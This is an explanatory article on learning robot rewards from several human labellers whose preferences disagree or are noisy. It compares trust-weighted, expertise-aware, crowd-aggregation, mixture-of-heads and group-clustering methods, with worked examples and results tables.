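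A single expert who judges by the true reward but presses the wrong key 25 percent of the time also chooses A with probability 0.69. The two cases give the same probabilities at every gap, not only at 2, so even unlimited pooled answers can't show whether one expert in four is reversed or all four are careless. Recording who gave each answer makes it possible to tell, because four careless experts would each choose A 69 percent of the time, whereas here three choose it 88 percent of the time and one 12 percent.

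If two equally strong experts disagree about everything, the pooled probability is 0.5 for every pair, and the learner assigns all behaviour the same reward. Most disagreements are partial. If one expert cares only about the walker's speed and another only about its smoothness, both prefer a clip that is faster and smoother. Their answers cancel out when the faster clip is jerkier by the same amount. A reward fitted to their pooled answers gives each feature slightly less than half the weight that the expert who cares about it would give it.

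### A trust value for each expert

TriTrust-PBRL, the method that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proposes, uses the record of who answered. It extends PEBBLE with a trust value α for each expert, while all the experts share one reward model. The probability that expert k prefers A is

P_k(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k·[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a separate rationality parameter for each expert. This parameter, the trust in that expert, can be negative. When an expert chooses A over B, the choice is evidence that A is better if trust is positive, almost no evidence if trust is near zero, and evidence that B is better if trust is negative.

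The program learns the trust values and the reward together. After each answer, the slope of the loss with respect to an expert's trust is

(predicted probability of A − answer) × predicted gap

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Say the reward model predicts a gap of 2 and the expert's trust is 0.5, which makes the predicted probability of A 0.73. If the expert picks A, the slope is −0.54 and training raises the trust. If the expert picks B, the slope is 1.46 and training lowers it by more. An expert who answers at random produces an average slope of 0.46, which pushes the trust down towards zero, where the average slope is also zero. An expert who keeps picking B pushes it below zero, and from then on the learner reverses their answers.

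Only the product of trust and gap affects the predictions, so the program fixes the scale by dividing all the trust values by the largest absolute value. The expert with that value then has a trust of 1 or −1. The program also gives less weight to answers from experts whose trust is close to zero. In a test on the walker with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed one, the policy's return was about 950 with this weighting but levelled off near 550 without it, probably because the reward model kept learning from the random answers.

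### How the reward can end up reversed

If every reward gap and every trust value changes sign, their products stay the same. For example, a trust of 1 and a gap of 2 give the same prediction as a trust of −1 and a gap of −2. The loss is therefore the same for the true reward and its opposite, but a policy trained on the opposite would learn to behave as badly as possible.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* proves that, apart from this sign and a harmless constant, unlimited answers determine both the reward and the trust values. The proof requires that comparisons link all the trajectories and that shared pairs link the experts. It doesn't cover the paper's robot experiments, where every expert judges different pairs and only the shared reward model connects their answers.

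The sign depends on the method's starting point. At first, the reward model predicts a gap of zero for every pair, and all the experts have equal trust. The first update is therefore an ordinary fit to the pooled answers, and the majority determines its direction. With three aligned experts and one reversed expert, the pooled answers favour the better clip with probability 0.69, so the reward model starts in the right direction and the reversed expert's trust then becomes negative. With one aligned expert and three reversed, that probability is 0.31, so the reward model starts in the wrong direction and the method ends up reversing the aligned expert's answers.

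### Tests of the majority rule

All the experts in these tests are programs with a rationality of 1 (reliable), 0 (random) or −1 (reversed). The first tests use 500 artificial trajectories with random features, without a robot or policy. Each of four experts labels 256 pairs. A run counts as correct if the correlation between the learned reward and the true one is above 0.5. The table shows the share of correct runs out of 200, each with a different random seed.

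| Experts | Start with zero gaps | Start with large random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Large random starting gaps give the reward model a direction before any expert has answered, and the trust values then adapt to that direction. Smaller gaps did little harm. When the typical starting gap was 0.5 or less, about what an ordinary neural network would produce, at least 92 percent of runs were correct for every mixture in which reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

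A second test covered all 66 ways of dividing ten experts among the three types (reliable, random and reversed), with 100 runs each. In runs that started from zero gaps, the reward had the correct sign about 99 percent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, about half the time when the two were equal, and hardly ever when reversed experts outnumbered reliable ones. Random experts had little influence on the sign. The method's assumption of a "reliable majority" therefore requires only that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones.

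The researchers also replaced the reversed expert with milder versions. When the expert was consistently but weakly reversed, the learned trust was negative in proportion to the strength of the reversal. Trust was close to zero for an expert who reversed half of their answers at random, and slightly positive for one who reversed a quarter. The reward had the correct sign in every run. But a single trust value has a weakness similar to pooling's. An expert who judges slow walks well but always picks the worse of two fast ones could also end up with a trust near zero, and the learner would lose their good answers about slow walks.

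### Policies trained with a reversed expert

In the tests with robots, three reliable experts and one reversed expert labelled separate pairs, and each method had ten runs. In a task where an arm sweeps an object to a target, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME, which looks for wrong labels without using experts' identities, reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and PEBBLE stayed near zero. On a two-legged runner, TriTrust-PBRL had a return of about 800, and RIME, the next-best method that learns from comparisons, had about 570.

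The lead was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random instead of in reverse, partly because fewer labels were wrong. One random expert among three reliable ones has the same effect on the pooled answers as a 12.5 percent error rate, compared with 25 percent for a reversed expert.

RIME wasn't designed for reversed experts, so these results show the value of knowing which expert gave each answer as well as the value of TriTrust-PBRL itself. A closer comparison is with a method that also uses the experts' identities. It has the same reward model but learns the probability that each expert gives the correct label, an approach that dates back to Dawid and Skene (1979). In the walker test with two random experts and one reversed expert, its return reached about 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust-PBRL's stayed at about 950.

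A consistently reversed expert can be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on the walker, two reliable experts, two random ones and a reversed one led to a return of 533. When a third random expert replaced the reversed one, the return was 263. The mathematics predicts such an advantage, because a learner can recover information from reversed answers but not from random ones. The advantage appeared in three of four such pairings, with five runs each, and had largely disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

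The method's task is easier in these simulations than it would be with a human crowd. The simulated experts differ only in a single number, and they share no mistakes. If most people in a crowd had the same bias, such as a preference for walkers that lean forward, the method would treat the biased majority as reliable and could reverse or ignore the preferences of people who judged correctly.

### Experts skilled in different areas

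A person can also be a good judge of some trajectories and a poor judge of others. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models this by letting β depend on both the expert and the pair of trajectories. Each simulated expert has an area where β is close to 1, and β falls towards zero outside it.

Suppose a pair of clips has a reward gap of 2, and one of four experts, the specialist, has β = 1 for this pair while the other three have β = 0.1. The specialist picks the better clip with probability 0.88, and each of the others does so with probability 0.55. If the program picks an expert at random, the probability of choosing the better clip is 0.63, and the learner infers a gap of only 0.54. Always asking the specialist avoids this underestimate without requiring more answers.

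Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this choice by training PEBBLE with four such experts on two tasks. They selected pairs of clips in three ways: by disagreement among several reward models, which is the usual method, by similarity between the clips, and by a combination of the two. The table shows the final return and its standard deviation over five runs.

| Expert asked | Pairs chosen for | Balancing a pole | Walker |
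|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most skilled for the pair | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most skilled for the pair | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most skilled for the pair | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most skilled expert gave much better results on the walker. The gain on the pole task is less certain because the results varied so much between runs.

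Similar clips are chosen because there may be no expert who is good at comparing clips from two different areas. An expert on slow walking and an expert on running might both struggle to compare a slow walk with a run. Similar clips are more likely to fall within one person's area, but they can also be so alike that the answer teaches the learner little. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that this is why choosing clips by similarity alone did worse on the pole task.

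The program knew every expert's β for every pair, which would be unknown for real people. The results therefore show how much could be gained from knowing who is good at what, not how much a practical method would achieve. Estimating each expert's areas of expertise is harder. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) learn a reward and each labeller's expertise together, and let the expertise vary with the situation. Their main setting consists of single decisions from a fixed dataset rather than whole trajectories. It assumes that no labeller's preferences are systematically reversed, and it uses a trusted set of labels to choose which version of the model to keep.

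An estimate of expertise also depends on what the person is trying to achieve. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) defines expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own objective. By this definition, someone who wants a walker to move slowly and consistently chooses the slower one is an expert. A learner that assumes everyone wants speed would rate the same person as unreliable. The paper's method therefore infers the objective and the expertise together. In simulations, its errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of inference that made wrong assumptions about either, although the simulations used demonstrations rather than comparisons.

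### Several answers to the same question

If several people judge the same pair, a program can combine their answers before it fits the reward. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate how reliable each person is and then combine the answers for each pair. In the setting they tested, everyone labeled every pair.

It may seem impossible to measure reliability without knowing the right answers, but agreement between people can be enough. Suppose three people err independently, at rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. Two people with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree on a share of pairs equal to

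[1 + (1 − 2e₁)·(1 − 2e₂)] / 2

The first two people therefore agree on 74 percent of pairs, the first and third on 58 percent, and the second and third on 56 percent. These figures give three equations for the three unknown error rates. The equations have two solutions, the true rates and the reversed rates of 90, 80 and 60 percent. As with TriTrust-PBRL, the answers alone can't determine which solution is correct, so the program has to assume that most people are right more often than wrong.

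Knowing how often each person is right can give better results than a majority vote. A majority vote among these three people is right 87.6 percent of the time, while the first person alone is right 90 percent of the time. The best way to combine independent answers is to weight each one by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so the first person outvotes the other two together.

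The calculation fails if people share a bias, because their agreement then makes them all look more reliable than they are. Difficult pairs have a similar effect, because people tend to get the same ones wrong. Asking everyone about every pair also limits how many pairs can be compared, since three answers about one pair could have covered three different pairs. TriTrust-PBRL needs only one answer per pair, but it then relies on the reward model to connect the experts' answers.

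### When disagreement isn't an error

The methods described so far assume that there is one true reward and that anyone who contradicts it is mistaken. If the fourth expert in the opening example really does prefer a slow walker, TriTrust-PBRL will count each of their answers as a vote for a fast one, so the expert would be better off not taking part.

An expert who has mixed up the keys gives the same labels as one who has the opposite preference, so the labels can't show which interpretation is right. Questions with an uncontroversial answer can help. For example, people who want fast walkers and people who want slow ones should both prefer a walker that stays upright to one that falls over. Someone who repeatedly picks the fallen walker has probably mixed up the keys, while someone who picks the upright one but otherwise favours slow clips probably does prefer slow walking. Such questions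 can also settle the sign of the reward, because a learner can reject any solution in which falling is better than standing. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* leaves this kind of outside reference point to future work.

Xue, An and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, try to make the learned reward more stable when labels conflict. Their reward model first converts each moment of behaviour into an internal description, and training keeps the distribution of these descriptions close to a fixed one. The method then combines several such models according to their confidence. This can prevent conflicting labels from causing large swings in the reward, but it still produces a single reward for everyone.

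### A reward made of several parts

PrefMoE is a more flexible form of shared reward. Yuan and colleagues split the reward model into a common part, which processes the states and actions over time, and four reward heads. For each trajectory, a small network called a gate assigns four weights that add up to 1, and the reward at each step is the weighted average of the heads' outputs. A penalty keeps the gate from sending everything to one head. The heads are meant to specialize in different standards of judgement, such as stability and forward progress.

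The researchers trained the reward models on fixed sets of human comparisons, then trained policies on recorded behaviour. The following table shows average scores over five runs. Walking and maze scores are on the benchmark's scale, and arm task scores are success rates. The one-head version is an earlier model that PrefMoE extends.

| Tasks | Labellers | Reward judged step by step | RIME, adapted to fixed labels | One head | Four heads |
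|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (6) | 100 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes (2) | 100 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5) | 10 | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement over the simplest model came from judging steps in context, which the version with one head already does. Adding heads raised the walking and running average by another 6.9 points, of which 4.2 came from the second head. Some of this further gain may be because four heads have more parameters than one. Yuan and colleagues don't compare PrefMoE with a single head of the same total size.

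A test that varied the number of labellers gives more direct evidence that the heads help with disagreement. The researchers drew the same number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. With ten people, one head and four heads did about equally well. As the number of people grew, the score with one head fell sharply, while the score with four heads hardly changed. More people probably brought more standards of judgement, which a single head had to average.

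PrefMoE also coped better with random errors. When the researchers flipped an additional 30 percent of the labels, it kept 88 percent of its score, compared with 74 percent for the version with one head. The adapted RIME lost the fewest points but started much lower, and PrefMoE stayed at least 14 points ahead of it. For the medium maze, the paper reports in its text that PrefMoE did slightly worse than the version with one head, but in its table PrefMoE has the higher score, 65.1 to 60.4.

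The gate computes its weights from the trajectory alone, with no information about who is judging it. PrefMoE can therefore apply one standard to slow walks and another to fast ones, but it can't represent two people who want different things from the same walk. If half of the labellers prefer one clip and half prefer the other, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5, just like an ordinary reward model's. The scores also come from the benchmark's reward, so they don't show whether the policy satisfied the people who labelled the clips.

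### Rewards for groups of users

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a small number of policies to serve users with different preferences. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a chosen number of groups and learns one reward for each group. They limit the number of policies with devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be very hard to repeat for every user's policy.

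PREC works in four stages:

1. It trains an encoder, a network that summarizes states and actions, on everyone's recorded trajectories. The encoder learns to predict how the state will change, without using any labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
2. It adds one reward model per group and assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels.
3. It retrains each reward model on its group's labels. Labels from other groups also count, at 5 percent of the normal weight, which keeps a small group's reward from depending entirely on a few people.
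4. It repeats the assignment and retraining eight times, then trains one policy for each reward model.

The 30 users in each experiment were programs, and they labelled single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. Each user scored a clip with a weighted average of three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and called it good if the score was above 0.5. Their scoring differed only in the weights. Each user labelled a different set of 50 or 100 clips, depending on the task.

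PREC was good at finding users with similar weights. The next table shows the silhouette score, averaged over four simulated robots. The score is close to 1 if users are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Number of groups | PREC | Best alternative | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

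All the alternatives except random grouping used each user's labels separately before grouping the users, and two of them even had access to the exact qualities that the users judged by. Kim and colleagues attribute PREC's advantage to learning the groups and the rewards together, so that labels from similar users make up for how few each person provides.

They then used each user's own weights to measure how satisfied that user would be with the policy they received. From the 30 results, they calculated the average, the average among the worst-off 30 percent, and the geometric mean, which is lower when satisfaction is unequal. With error-free labels, dividing users into three or five groups did better on all three measures than one shared reward, separate rewards for each user, and three existing methods for diverse users. This pattern largely held when the researchers added errors to 16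 or 28 percent of the labels.

Some users were still poorly satisfied with PREC. On the four-legged robot, average satisfaction was 0.47 out of 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off users. On the walker, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. In the same set of results, Kim and colleagues report a geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413 for a simpler version of PREC on the four-legged robot. At least one of these two numbers must be wrong, because a geometric mean can't be higher than the ordinary average of the same values.

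### One reward or several

Suppose seven users of a walking robot care only about speed and three care only about smoothness. A fast policy scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for smoothness, a smooth policy scores 0.2 for speed and 0.9 for smoothness, and a compromise policy scores 0.6 for both. The table shows how each policy would affect the users.

| Choice | Seven users who want speed | Three users who want smoothness | Average |
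|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy for everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Compromise for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One policy for each group | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

A shared reward that weights the two qualities by their number of supporters favours the fast policy and serves the minority poorly. More answers from the same population wouldn't change this. A designer could choose the compromise instead, but that would be a decision about fairness, which can't be derived from the pooled answers.

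Learning separate rewards avoids the conflict but leaves less data for each reward. The experiments with 50 labels per user had 1,500 labels in total. One shared reward can use all of them, a reward for one of three equal groups can use about 500, and a reward for a single user can use only 50. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so it would be about three times as large in a single user's reward as in a group's.

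The best choice therefore depends on how many labels each user can give. Kim and colleagues varied this number for the one-legged Hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per user, group rewards generally did much better than individual rewards or one shared reward, although the shared reward was among the best for the worst-off users. With 500 labels per user, individual rewards had the highest average and geometric mean. The shared reward became much worse for the worst-off users as the number rose from 100 to 500, perhaps because it fit the majority's preferences more precisely.

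Grouping can also treat a mistake as a preference. If several users mix up the "good" and "bad" buttons, PREC may put them in a group of their own and train a policy to do what they labelled as good, such as falling over. TriTrust-PBRL would correct this mistake, but it would also apply the same correction to a minority who meant their labels. Where a wrong policy could injure someone, it is therefore worth finding out why a group disagrees before training a robot on its labels.

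People may also disagree about one part of a task and agree about another. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* starts from the idea that users with different goals often follow similar safety principles. It tries to learn these principles from a crowd's comparisons and use them to restrict agents that learn other tasks. According to the paper, simply adding the reward learned from the crowd to the new task's reward has inherent limitations, so it uses a hierarchical method instead. For the walker, a similar division could mean learning from everyone's answers that it shouldn't fall, and from each group's answers how fast it should go.
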